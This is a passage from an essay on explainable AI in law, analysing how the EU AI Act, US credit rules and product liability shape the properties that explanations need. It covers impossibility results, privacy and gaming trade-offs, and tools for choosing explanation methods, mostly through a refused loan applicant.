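Mahale is right about the formal date. The Act applies from 2 August 2026, apart from the exceptions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. In July 2026, lawmakers used the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to postpone only the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general date.

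However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in the postponed part. According to a 2025 Council of the EU working paper on the proposed postponement, no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, even though Article 86 may already apply. Until then, the right to an explanation under Article 86 therefore covers no systems.

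As amended, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every high-risk system in use today belongs to this group. This is a strong answer to the objection that Annex III already lists the systems and nobody needs Article 6 to read the list. A court could still disagree, but the texts support Darapaneni and colleagues on the practical question. Someone who asks for an explanation now should rely on the GDPR or, for a consumer loan, on the Consumer Credit Directive.

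This also weakens Mahale's concern that people can already demand explanations while providers do not yet have to keep the records needed to support them, because in practice the right and the record-keeping duties begin together.

Under Article 111(2), a private lender's applicants may never gain a right under Article 86, even after 2027, if the lender introduced its system in 2025 and never significantly changes the design. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider can even go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so there may be disputes over whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

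### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for them. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, and it advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of employment" could be enough, without stating that two years and four months would have led to approval.

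The rule therefore requires faithfulness but little actionability. The commentary requires a lender to disclose a factor even if the applicant may not understand how it relates to credit risk.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars that applied these duties to complex algorithms. Lenders could not use a model's complexity to excuse a failure to give specific reasons, or pick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. Darapaneni and colleagues report that the regulator withdrew its circulars on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the statute, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to derive them from an opaque model.

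Darapaneni and colleagues' account of the right to explanation also covers a Colorado statute, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Translating the rules into properties

Fresz and colleagues considered four legal uses of explanations: decisions by company directors, the right to explanation, product safety and product liability. For each use, they worked out what the explanation has to achieve and then which of their 17 properties it needs. The second version of their paper has three columns, because product safety and product liability both require finding defects in the model:

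| Property | Directors' decisions | Right to explanation | Product safety and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement between methods, as a substitute for faithfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | – |
| Same explanation on every run | Yes | Yes | – |
| Contrast with other outcomes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Compactness | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fit with the reader's needs | Yes | Yes | – |
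| Suitably complex inputs and interactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interactivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certainty | Of output and explanation | Of output and explanation | Of output |
| A way to object | – | Yes | – |
| Storage | Yes | – | Yes |
| What to explain | The decision, training data | The decision | The model, its decisions, training data |
| Reader | Laypeople and domain experts | Laypeople | Machine-learning experts |

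They set no requirement for four properties: similar explanations for similar cases, presentation, agreement with prior knowledge, and computing time.

The column for directors is based on a 2011 judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, known as ISION. Directors who lack expertise can rely on an outside adviser if the adviser is independent and qualified, the directors supply all the relevant information, and they carefully check whether the advice is plausible. Otherwise, they may have to compensate the company for a bad decision. Some legal scholars argue that directors who use AI advice can simply compare it with their market knowledge and experience. Fresz and colleagues reply that a plausibility check has to examine the advice itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions, which directors cannot do if they see only the output.

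### A refused applicant and a defective product

The right to explanation and product liability require explanations with different properties because they serve different purposes. Under the right to explanation, a refused applicant needs to understand one decision and be able to object to it, so the explanation should be short, the same on every run and easy for a layperson to understand.

Product liability covers harm from defective products, such as injury or damaged property. The EU's new directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, claimants will gain a right to evidence and may benefit from a presumption that the product was defective, which the manufacturer can rebut. Fresz and colleagues add that a manufacturer cannot escape liability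 just because it could not foresee how its AI would behave in a particular dangerous situation.

A manufacturer therefore wants to find defects before they hurt anyone. Suppose a developer suspects that a skin-cancer app relies on the rulers that doctors photograph beside moles. A method that detects only this reliance would be very incomplete, but it could reveal a serious defect. It would be useful even if its results varied between runs, because the developer can run it many times and investigate anything suspicious. But it would be useless to a patient who wanted to understand a diagnosis.

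Explanations are better at showing that a product has a defect than at proving that it has none. This favours the injured person, who needs to show only one defect, over a manufacturer defending the whole product. Fresz and colleagues consider readable models the closest thing to a guarantee that there are no defects, and recommend combining documentation with several explanation methods where developers cannot build such a model.

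The properties are the researchers' interpretation of the law, and some of their choices are debatable. They require explanations to be stored for directors and manufacturers but not for the right to explanation, because an organisation can generate an explanation on request. But a lender that has since retrained its model can't reproduce the explanation for an earlier loan refusal unless it kept the old model and the applicant's data. An applicant who goes to court needs the stored explanation as much as a director does.

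The second version also predates the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Fresz and colleagues recommend giving refused applicants both counterfactuals and feature attributions, since a counterfactual reveals little about how the model reached its decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell applicants how different data would have changed the result, which weakens the legal case for requiring both. The ruling supports their emphasis on faithfulness and compactness but limits completeness, because a full description of every step would fail the court's test.

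Fresz and colleagues hoped that technical standards would make the legal requirements more specific, and mentioned a draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254, which ISO and IEC published in 2025. The specification describes different stakeholders' aims for explanations and gives guidance on which methods suit those aims at each stage of a system's life. Organisations can use it to justify their choice of method, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that the AI Act reserves for harmonised European standards.

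### Do people need a justification instead?

Górski considers technical explanations unsuitable for consumers. Developers created explanation methods mainly to improve their models, and laypeople rarely know what to do with the results. A lender that sends an applicant a list of attributions may comply formally without helping them act, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

The alternative is a legal justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argues from them to the decision. Górski compares this with a court judgment. Judges are expected to give reasons that others can examine, not to publish their brain activity. Judges who rely on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

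Górski finds some support for this in existing law. The Consumer Credit Directive requires the explanation to cover the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board also recommend explaining why the types of data used are relevant. The refused applicant would then learn why the lender considers time in a job relevant to repayment, as well as how many points it took off their score.

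But the legal argument is weaker than Górski suggests. A lender can explain how automated processing affected a decision without defending the decision as fair. The experimental evidence is also indirect, because the studies Górski cites include lawyers who looked at highlighted passages of text, not consumers reading about their own loans. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which Górski does not discuss, already rejects some of the practices Górski criticises, such as handing someone a complex formula. The ruling requires an intelligible account of what the company did, which is more than raw technical output but less than a full justification.

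A justification can also give false reasons for a decision. Górski accepts that the factors behind a judge's decision can differ from the reasons the judge gives, and this is a danger when a company justifies its own model. Suppose a lender's model refused someone mainly because of their postcode, and an employee wrote a letter blaming their low income. The letter could meet every standard of legal reasoning and still hide possible discrimination. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications, with logical rules to limit false statements. Unless someone compared the text with the scoring model, this would make convincing but false reasons easier to produce.

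### Technical explanations as evidence

A technical explanation can provide the evidence to test such a letter. Górski acknowledges that an explanation showing that a model discriminates by age could support a claim in court. The applicant does not need to understand the calculation if an expert, a regulator or a judge can examine it for them. The procedure for trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes this possible.

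For this to work, readers need to know what the explanation can prove. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes presenting each explanation with a card that describes its meaning and limitations. Providers could use the cards to help meet their duties under Article 13, and deployers could use them when answering requests under Article 86. The refused applicant's card could state that the attributions compare the applicant with the average applicant and do not show what would have led to approval.

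Technical evidence can also be unreliable, because two honest experts who use different reasonable methods could give a court opposite answers. Mahale constructed a four-step decision process and compared two reasonable methods of finding the step responsible for the outcome. The methods disagreed in 52 of 60 runs. One usually identified the step that retrieved information, and the other always identified the step that acted on it. Mahale also cites a companion study in which 73.2% of pairs of defensible analysis choices led to opposite conclusions about a claim about a model's inner workings.

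Mahale concludes that whoever submits such evidence must state which question it answers, and that providers need to record enough for others to repeat the analysis. For a loan refusal, that would mean keeping the model version, the applicant's data, the comparison group and the explanation program's settings.

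## Can one explanation have all the properties at once?

For a small model, one explanation can come close to having all the properties. The loan formula is its own explanation, and it is faithful, complete, brief and the same on every run. With more complicated models, improving one property often makes another worse. Some of these conflicts are mathematical, so no method can avoid them while certain conditions hold. Better design or separate explanations for different readers reduce the others.

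### Completeness and compactness

A short explanation has to leave things out. If a score depends on 250 criteria, as SCHUFA's old one did, a letter with four reasons omits 246. Fresz and colleagues suggest making each explanation as complete as its user can understand, for example by letting people choose how many inputs to see. An applicant could start with four reasons and open the full list on request, while an auditor could start with the full list.

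Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer could work out the probability of every output from it, so their term covers completeness as well as faithfulness. In simplified form, their result is:

Model's error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The model's error is large when it gives the right outputs a low probability. The task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the right output. If the task is complex and the model is good at it, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should expect explanations to remain incomplete.

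The theorem restricts explanations of models that write text or generate images more than explanations of the lender's model. A tiny program can print "refuse", so the complexity of a yes-or-no output is close to zero and the inequality rules out almost nothing. By this definition, the word "refused" is a completely faithful explanation of a refusal, although it gives no reason. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good credit model must be too complicated to explain.

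In an experiment with small formulas, *Evolving Explanations* (2026) also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a formula's complexity and the length of its verbal explanation.

### Faithfulness and comprehensibility

Simplifying an explanation can make it false. For example, the variant of the loan formula doubles the weight on debt for anyone earning less than €35,000. "Every €10,000 of debt lowers your score by 4 points" is easy to understand but wrong for these low earners, who lose 8 points. Including the rule for low earners makes the explanation accurate but harder to follow.

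A local explanation can avoid this conflict. The refused applicant earns €30,000, so "at your current income, every €10,000 of debt costs you 8 points" is both simple and true. Fresz and colleagues also accept some simplification if the explanation makes it explicit. However, for a neural network that combines thousands of pixels, there may be no simple statement that is also true.

### Confidence and privacy

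Fresz and colleagues want explanations to include the model's confidence, but they warn that this can help someone find out whose data the model was trained on. Models are typically more confident about records from their training data than about new ones, as *AdaMixup* (2025) describes. An attacker who has a person's record can enter it into the model and guess that it was in the training data if the confidence exceeds some threshold.

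Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' ages, weights and blood values to predict who will need treatment again. An employer enters an employee's results from a routine check-up. The model gives a prediction with 99% confidence, while similar records outside its training data usually get about 85%. The employer may conclude that the employee was a patient at the clinic. This could be wrong, because a model can also give very high confidence for an easy case that was not in its training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) identifies such false positives as a major weakness of membership inference attacks.

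Leaving out the confidence figure does not solve the problem. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, attributions can themselves have different statistical patterns for training records than for other records. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that better attributions can leak more information, so faithfulness may also conflict with privacy.

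Fresz and colleagues suggest limiting how many explanations a person can request. A lender could also check each applicant's identity and show them only the confidence for their own file. These limits fail once an organisation publishes a readable copy of an opaque model, and *SoK* warns that such a copy can leak more than the original. But a main cause of the leak is overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training cases, so developers can ease the conflict between explanation and privacy by reducing overfitting.

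### Detail and gaming

People can learn from a precise explanation which recorded values to change, even if the facts behind them stay the same. An applicant who learns that a debt of €2,500 is low enough could borrow €17,500 from a relative, use it to repay the bank and apply again. The recorded debt falls, but the applicant owes as much as before. Job applicants can exploit a hiring model in the same way by faking GitHub activity.

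The lender could give vaguer reasons, but honest applicants would then lose useful advice, and detail does no harm when people respond by actually paying off their debts. It is better to verify the inputs, for example by asking about private loans, and to avoid inputs that are easy to fake. The lender can also show the exact weights only to auditors, much as courts can examine a trade secret without showing it to the applicant.

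### Recourse and stability

Useful advice sometimes has to change abruptly between similar cases. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) illustrates this with a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person stands out enough from the background. The best advice is to make the person darker if they are slightly darker than the background, and lighter if they are slightly lighter. If the advice changed gradually from "darker" to "lighter", at some point it would have to be "change nothing", even though the website rejects that photo too. Advice that always helps must therefore switch abruptly, so two nearly identical photos get opposite instructions.

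In tests on such photos, LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods all produced a uniform map for one rejected photo, which gave its owner no usable advice.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for any reasonable definition of a sufficient improvement, there is some model for which no attribution method can provide both recourse and stability. This result does not apply to the loan formula, because more income, less debt and more years in the job help everyone. For other models, they suggest offering a set of options. The owner of the photo could learn that either darker or lighter would work, and the owners of similar photos would get similar lists.

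### Rankings after retraining

Correlated inputs create another conflict. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. The two inputs carry much of the same information, so a model may rely more on income after one training run and more on the ratio after another. Any fixed ranking of the two is then false for one of the models. Caraker and colleagues show in a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to every such model, stay the same after retraining and determine which of any two inputs matters more.

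They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models and reporting a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. This suits a researcher who wants to know what generally predicts missed payments. But a refused applicant needs a ranking faithful to the one model used to refuse them, and a tie could misdescribe that model. The purpose of the ranking therefore determines which property to give up.

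### What attributions cannot settle

A refused applicant might assume that a negative attribution for income means that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods do not justify such conclusions. Their theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy two axioms:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the comparison group.
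- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate effect for each input, every input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as proof that the two axioms cannot coexist, which is a mistake.)

Suppose lenders A and B each score people on income alone. Both compare the applicant, who earns €30,000, with two past applicants who earned €10,000 and €60,000:

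| Income | Score at lender A | Score at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 9 | 17 |
| €25,000 | 12 | 14 |
| €30,000 (the applicant) | 13 | 13 |
| €35,000 | 14 | 12 |
| €60,000 | 27 | 19 |

The two past applicants average 18 points at both lenders, so income gets an attribution of 13 − 18 = −5 at both. But a €5,000 raise would add a point at lender A and subtract one at lender B. The applicant cannot tell from the −5 which would happen.

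Bilodeau and colleagues consider every possible rule for inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions, such as "if the attribution is negative, a higher income will help". They prove that:

Sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

For this question, the two terms are the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right about a model whose score rises and about one whose score falls. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the maximum, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

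The theorem has two main conditions. The comparison group must include values outside the range of changes in question, such as €10,000 and €60,000 for the range from €25,000 to €35,000. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in any way near the applicant and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but weighted sums do not.

The −5 is still correct despite the theorem, since the applicant is five points below the comparison group's average. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so attributions could still be informative about the models people use. To check, the researchers trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, then tested whether attributions revealed in which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing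 in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to tiny changes, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

Some questions can still be answered, since gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes and all the methods work for weighted sums. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly, and entering an income of €35,000 would answer the applicant's question in one run. Broader questions take more runs. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it would take about 20,000 runs to detect, more than 90% of the time and without false alarms, whether a model reacts to small changes in 10 pixels. A lender that wants to give advice should therefore run its model on the proposed changes instead of basing the advice on a list of attributions.

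### Properties that depend on others

Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, argue that lists of properties mix goals of very different kinds and treat them as equals. They classify each goal along three axes:

| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Target: what the goal concerns | The AI system (fairness), the explanation method (faithfulness), the explanation itself (complexity), the people involved (trust), the institution (accountability) |
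| Functional role: what the goal is for | Knowledge, action, protection from harm, people's experience, moral or legal justification |
| Mode of justification: why the goal counts | Measurable facts (accuracy), usefulness for another goal (intuitiveness), ethical values (fairness), rules about which requirements apply (legal compliance) |

Who has to act depends on the target. An explanation may reveal that a lender's model discriminates, but only changing the model can make its decisions fair.

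Some goals also depend on others. For example, Zhang and colleagues say that trust and accountability rely on faithfulness and stability. A lender that made its explanations more persuasive but less faithful might gain its customers' trust while giving them less reason to trust it.

Zhang and colleagues draw these dependencies as a graph with arrows from each property to those that depend on it. One of their two cases is human oversight, for example by a loan officer who can overrule the lender's model. They start with two final goals, responsibility and performance. To be responsible, the officer needs enough knowledge of the case, self-control, the power to change the outcome and intentions that suit the job. They then work backwards from the goals to the properties the explanations need, such as being understandable, timely and suited to the context.

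Researchers can already implement and measure faithfulness, stability and actionability, but understandability and fit with the context still lack precise definitions. Properties that are achievable separately may also require different techniques. Most of the properties rely on attributions, while actionability is easier to achieve with explanations based on concepts that people recognise. An explanation can directly supply only one of the officer's four conditions for responsibility, the knowledge, while the bank has to provide the power to overrule the model.

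Parts of the graph are debatable. Zhang and colleagues make performance depend on security and safety, which depend on the AI system's robustness, which in turn depends on stable explanations. But a model can be robust without any explanation, so the last link makes sense only if it means that people need stable explanations to check or improve the model's robustness.

The researchers acknowledge that the classification and the graphs rest on their judgement. They settled disagreements by discussion, have not tested the graphs on a large scale, and invite other experts to propose alternatives.

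### The case for readable models

Rudin would avoid many of these conflicts by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. In Fokkema and colleagues' summary of the argument, explanations added afterwards are often unfaithful or not detailed enough for such decisions. A readable model needs no separate account of how it works, so nobody has to choose between a short account and a faithful one. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but note that large language models have no known readable design.

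Readable models do not remove every conflict. A weighted sum of 250 criteria is still long, and publishing its weights makes the model easier to game. Retraining can also change the reasons for a decision. Caraker and colleagues point out that the lasso, a common way of fitting weighted sums with few inputs, keeps one of several correlated inputs and drops the rest. A lender that retrained such a model might start using the debt ratio instead of income, and applicants would then get different reasons even though both versions are readable.

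The main objection is that readable models may predict less accurately. For tables of data, the 2026 regression benchmarks from the opening section suggest that the loss of accuracy is often small but not always zero. Those benchmarks tested predictions of numbers, so they are only indirect evidence about approving or refusing loans. Suzuki and Wang's theorem gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy in loan decisions, since it has little bearing on yes-or-no outputs.

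Limiting a model to a few inputs can also lower its accuracy, as it appeared to do in Rossberg and colleagues' models for predicting smoking. A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by using its own past loans to train a readable and an opaque model and comparing their errors. If the opaque model were right one percentage point more often, it would make 100 fewer mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. The lender would have to weigh that gain against no longer being able to give refused applicants a reliable reason.

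## Can a list tell an organisation which explanation method to use?

A list of properties can help rule out unsuitable explanation methods, but nobody has yet shown that a selection tool built on such a list finds the method that serves readers best. Organisations would benefit from help with this choice. In the survey of researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a main reason for choosing a method, 47.1% gave popularity, and only 29.4% gave rigorous research.

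### From legal articles to a score

Sovrano and colleagues rank ten methods by how well they could support the explanations that the EU's AI Act requires. They chose methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and rated each from 1 (property absent) to 5 (fully present) on seven sub-properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

A legal expert on the team then worked out which sub-properties each article requires. Mandatory sub-properties get a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. In the team's reading, Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, requires explanations with few inputs, while Article 11, on technical documentation, requires detailed ones.

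Next, a filter removes methods with the wrong scope or timing. Article 86 calls for a local explanation of a decision already made, which excludes partial dependence plots because they show an input's average effect across many cases. Article 11 calls for a global explanation available before any particular decision, which excludes LIME, Anchors and the counterfactual methods.

The table shows the weights for Article 86 and the ratings of two methods that pass the filter:

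| Group | Sub-property | Weight | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Names only inputs that mattered | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Faithfulness | Omits no input that mattered | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Faithfulness | Covers the model's full rationale | – | 3 | 3 |
| Robustness | Stability | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness | Resists deliberate manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Complexity | Names few inputs | 1 | 3 | 5 |
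| Complexity | Gives a high level of detail | – | 3 | 3 |

The final step is to average the ratings within each group and then across the groups:

Group score = sum of (weight × rating / 5) / sum of weights

Compliance score = average of the group scores

SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness [(1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5] and 0.6 for complexity. Its compliance score is therefore 0.80, the highest. Anchors gets 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.33 for robustness [(1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5] and 1.0 for complexity. Its compliance score is 0.68, the second highest.

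SHAP also comes first for the other articles, scoring 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11. Sovrano and colleagues do not suggest using it alone. For Article 86, for example, they would add counterfactuals or simple rules when readers need a less complex explanation.

The scores are easy to misread. A method with the lowest rating on everything would still score 20%, because a rating of 1 counts as 0.2, yet Sovrano and colleagues write that the scores can be read as a percentage of regulatory alignment. They warn that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods and that a high score does not prove compliance.

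### How an average can hide a failure

Anchors comes second even though it has the lowest possible rating on stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory. A refused loan applicant might get a different rule each time the lender ran the program. Because the ranking averages the ratings, a good rating for short rules offsets the poor one for stability.

Shortness has so much influence because the three groups count equally and it is the only complexity requirement under Article 86. It therefore determines a third of the score. The two faithfulness requirements determine a sixth each, although all three requirements are mandatory. If each sub-property counted only by its legal weight, Anchors would score 0.64 and drop to fifth place.

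A minimum threshold would prevent a method's strength on one property from compensating for its failure on another. If every method needed at least a 3 on stability, only four of the ten would remain for Article 86: SHAP, the rule-extraction methods RuleFit and RuleSHAP, and ICE, which plots how the output for each case changes with one input. Sovrano and colleagues mention that engineers can select methods once an organisation has set minimum thresholds, but their formula doesn't include any.

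Thresholds are hard to set, however. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that no established thresholds exist and suggests comparing explanations with naive or random ones instead. But an explanation of a loan refusal could beat a random one and still be inadequate. A lender would have to set its own threshold, such as requiring two runs to produce the same main reasons for 99 out of 100 applicants.

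Another alternative to averaging is Pareto selection, which discards a method only if some other method is at least as good on every property and better on one. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) uses it to choose methods for models that run on very small devices. Applying Pareto selection to the Article 86 ratings would leave SHAP, Anchors and two counterfactual-style methods, CEM and DiCE. The organisation would then see that it had to choose between stability and brevity, but it could still choose an unstable method, so it is safer to apply the threshold first.

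### How much depends on the ratings

ChatGPT-4o produced the first ratings. Sovrano and colleagues then reviewed them against the research literature, changed every one, and settled disagreements by re-examining the literature together. The ranking therefore depends on their judgement, and they do not report how often they disagreed.

They raised or lowered all the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings within each group stayed the same. But they did not vary the ratings, where small changes can matter more. Anchors scores 0.678, just ahead of RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE, which are tied at 0.667. If Anchors had received a 4 instead of a 5 for naming few inputs, it would have scored 0.61 and come fifth.

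SHAP's first place also depends on how stability is scored. Sovrano and colleagues define stability as resistance to small changes in the input, but they give Anchors, CEM and DiCE a 1 for stability because their results vary between runs. The results of the sampled version of SHAP vary between runs too, as in the German credit example. If SHAP also received a 1, its score would fall to 0.667, and Anchors would come first.

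This problem does not arise for models whose SHAP values can be calculated exactly, so an organisation should rate the specific program it will run rather than the method in general. It could also replace expert ratings with measurements. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a card that describes the method in one part and lists its measured performance in the other. The organisation would still have to choose the measures, which can give conflicting results.

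Sovrano and colleagues do not rank readable models that make the predictions themselves, so a lender cannot use the scores to find out whether a simple formula would be better than an opaque model with SHAP. The seven sub-properties also leave out actionability. This matters for Article 86 because a faithful and stable list of factors may contain nothing that the applicant could change to get the loan.

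### Tools that leave the choice open

Other tools structure the work that comes before choosing a method. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) presents a one-page form for describing how well a system can explain itself. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design procedure of three questions: who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* (Patel, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, begins with interviews about what people want explained. *A Conceptual Model for Implementing Explainable AI by Design* (van den Berg, Kuiper and colleagues, 2023) maps the decisions that developers face, based on work at two Dutch financial firms.

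| Tool | What the user supplies | What comes out | How its developers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoresheet | Ticks and short answers about a system | A profile without a total score | Filled it in for six systems |
| Who, what and how | The reader, the content and the format | A method and a way to present it | One imagined hospital case |
| Ottawa framework | Interviews with stakeholders | Requirements and candidate methods | 26 interviews, four of six tasks |
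| Dutch model | Decisions in 18 categories | An overview, but no recommended method | Two focus groups |

Users of the scoresheet first identify the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable risk. They then record whether explanations reliably reflect the system's reasoning and what the developers did to ensure this. They also tick the questions the system can answer, such as "why?", "what if?" and "how to be?" (how to change the inputs to get a certain outcome).

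A completed sheet can show a weakness that a total score would hide. One of the six examples is a service robot whose planning program logs what it did and why. Explanations based on the log are reliable and answer many kinds of question, but a developer has to assemble each one by hand. A hospital that needed explanations within minutes could rule out the system for that reason.

Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a bank could also use the sheet to specify a new loan system. For refused applicants, the bank might require answers to both "why?" and "how to be?". A supplier that offered only SHAP attributions would not meet this requirement, because attributions do not state what change would be enough to get the loan approved. But a tick on the sheet shows only that the system can answer a type of question, not that its answers are feasible or easy to understand.

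The Dutch model covers more of the development process. Van den Berg and colleagues interviewed 15 employees of a business lender and a bank about four uses of AI, including accepting new customers and managing arrears. They identified 46 types of decision about explainability and grouped them into 17 categories. The focus groups led them to add another, the data used to train and test the AI system.

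The categories include the system's risks, its stakeholders and the kind of model. The kind of model can largely determine which explanation method to use. Several interviewees preferred a readable model even if it performed slightly worse, though a risk manager preferred the better-performing one as long as its inputs and outputs made sense. A team that works through the categories is less likely to overlook this choice, but van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the categories does not guide people in using it.

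### From a reader's question to a method

Dhar and colleagues demonstrate their procedure with a hospital model that estimates whether a patient with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The explanation is for a clinician who has medical expertise but little technical knowledge or time. It has to cover one patient and require little computation, so Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP. The clinician sees a bar chart of the main factors, with a sentence below it summarising the reasons. The factors are a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15).

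At each step, Dhar and colleagues also consider whom the choice leaves out. Designing for the clinician, for instance, may leave the patient without an explanation. This question is a useful addition to a selection procedure because a method can suit its chosen reader while someone else needs the explanation more.

However, the sentence in the example gives multiple prior readmissions as the third reason, while the chart shows high blood pressure. A clinician could not tell which was right. Choosing a faithful method therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation, and someone has to check the final text against the method's output.

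Patel's framework gives the readers more influence. Developers carry out up to six tasks:

1. Find the people who need explanations.
2. Ask them what they want to know.
3. Turn their questions into requirements.
4. Look for existing methods that could meet the requirements.
5. Show people the resulting explanations and ask whether they are adequate.
6. If they are not, write requirements for a modified or new method.

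Patel tried the first four tasks on a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before impact. The 26 interviewees included drivers, pedestrians, lawyers, first responders and AI developers. One asked why the system had failed to recognise these vehicles when it had avoided many other obstacles. Another asked whether it could recognise flashing lights and sirens. A lawyer wondered why it would switch off if it had not recognised the danger.

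These questions rule out some obvious choices, such as LIME or a saliency map, which could highlight parts of the camera image but would not show how the emergency vehicles differed from obstacles that the car had avoided. Patel suggests adding examples of similar scenes that the system had handled correctly, or using a method that combines highlighted regions with a written justification.

Explaining why Autopilot switched off is harder still, because the answer may depend on several models that detect objects, plan the route and control the car. Patel concludes that developers would have to combine explanations of these models. A list of properties would not have shown this, because an explanation of one model can be faithful, stable and short without covering the sequence of events that the lawyer asked about.

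### Would two users reach the same answer?

None of these studies compared the results of two people applying the tool independently to the same case. Only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet, and no second analyst repeated Patel's classification of the interviews. Several signs suggest that users would disagree with each other.

In the hospital example, Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP for a clinician and rely on the presentation to make it understandable. Their table of methods matches SHAP with developers and auditors, and counterfactuals with professionals such as clinicians, though they describe these matches as starting points. They also warn elsewhere that a common version of SHAP can be slow because it often queries the model hundreds of times. Another team using the same table could choose a different method because computing resources are limited.

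The scoresheet also leaves room for interpretation. When Winikoff and colleagues applied it to a system that explains the behaviour of several cooperating agents, the system's three question types did not clearly match those on the sheet. They classified "When do agents do this?" as related to "how to be?", but someone else might have ticked "other".

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that such matching is unreliable in general. People ask questions in everyday language, but most explanation systems require someone to select a technique. They cite a study that found some questions in a widely used question bank hard to tell apart. Winikoff and colleagues drew their question types from the same bank, so the difficulty probably also affects the scoresheet.

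Vlases and Morrison would use a language model to pass each user's typed question to one of several explanation programs. A lender would then not have to choose one method for everyone. An applicant who asked "What would have got me the loan?" could receive a counterfactual, while an auditor who asked which inputs mattered could receive attributions.

Vlases and Morrison built an example with four techniques for medical images but did not test it with users. The language model could also choose the wrong technique, and the user might not notice that a plausible answer addressed a slightly different question. Vlases and Morrison suggest comparing the system with one in which people choose the technique themselves, which would be a good test of whether the matching helps.

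### Do the chosen explanations help their readers?

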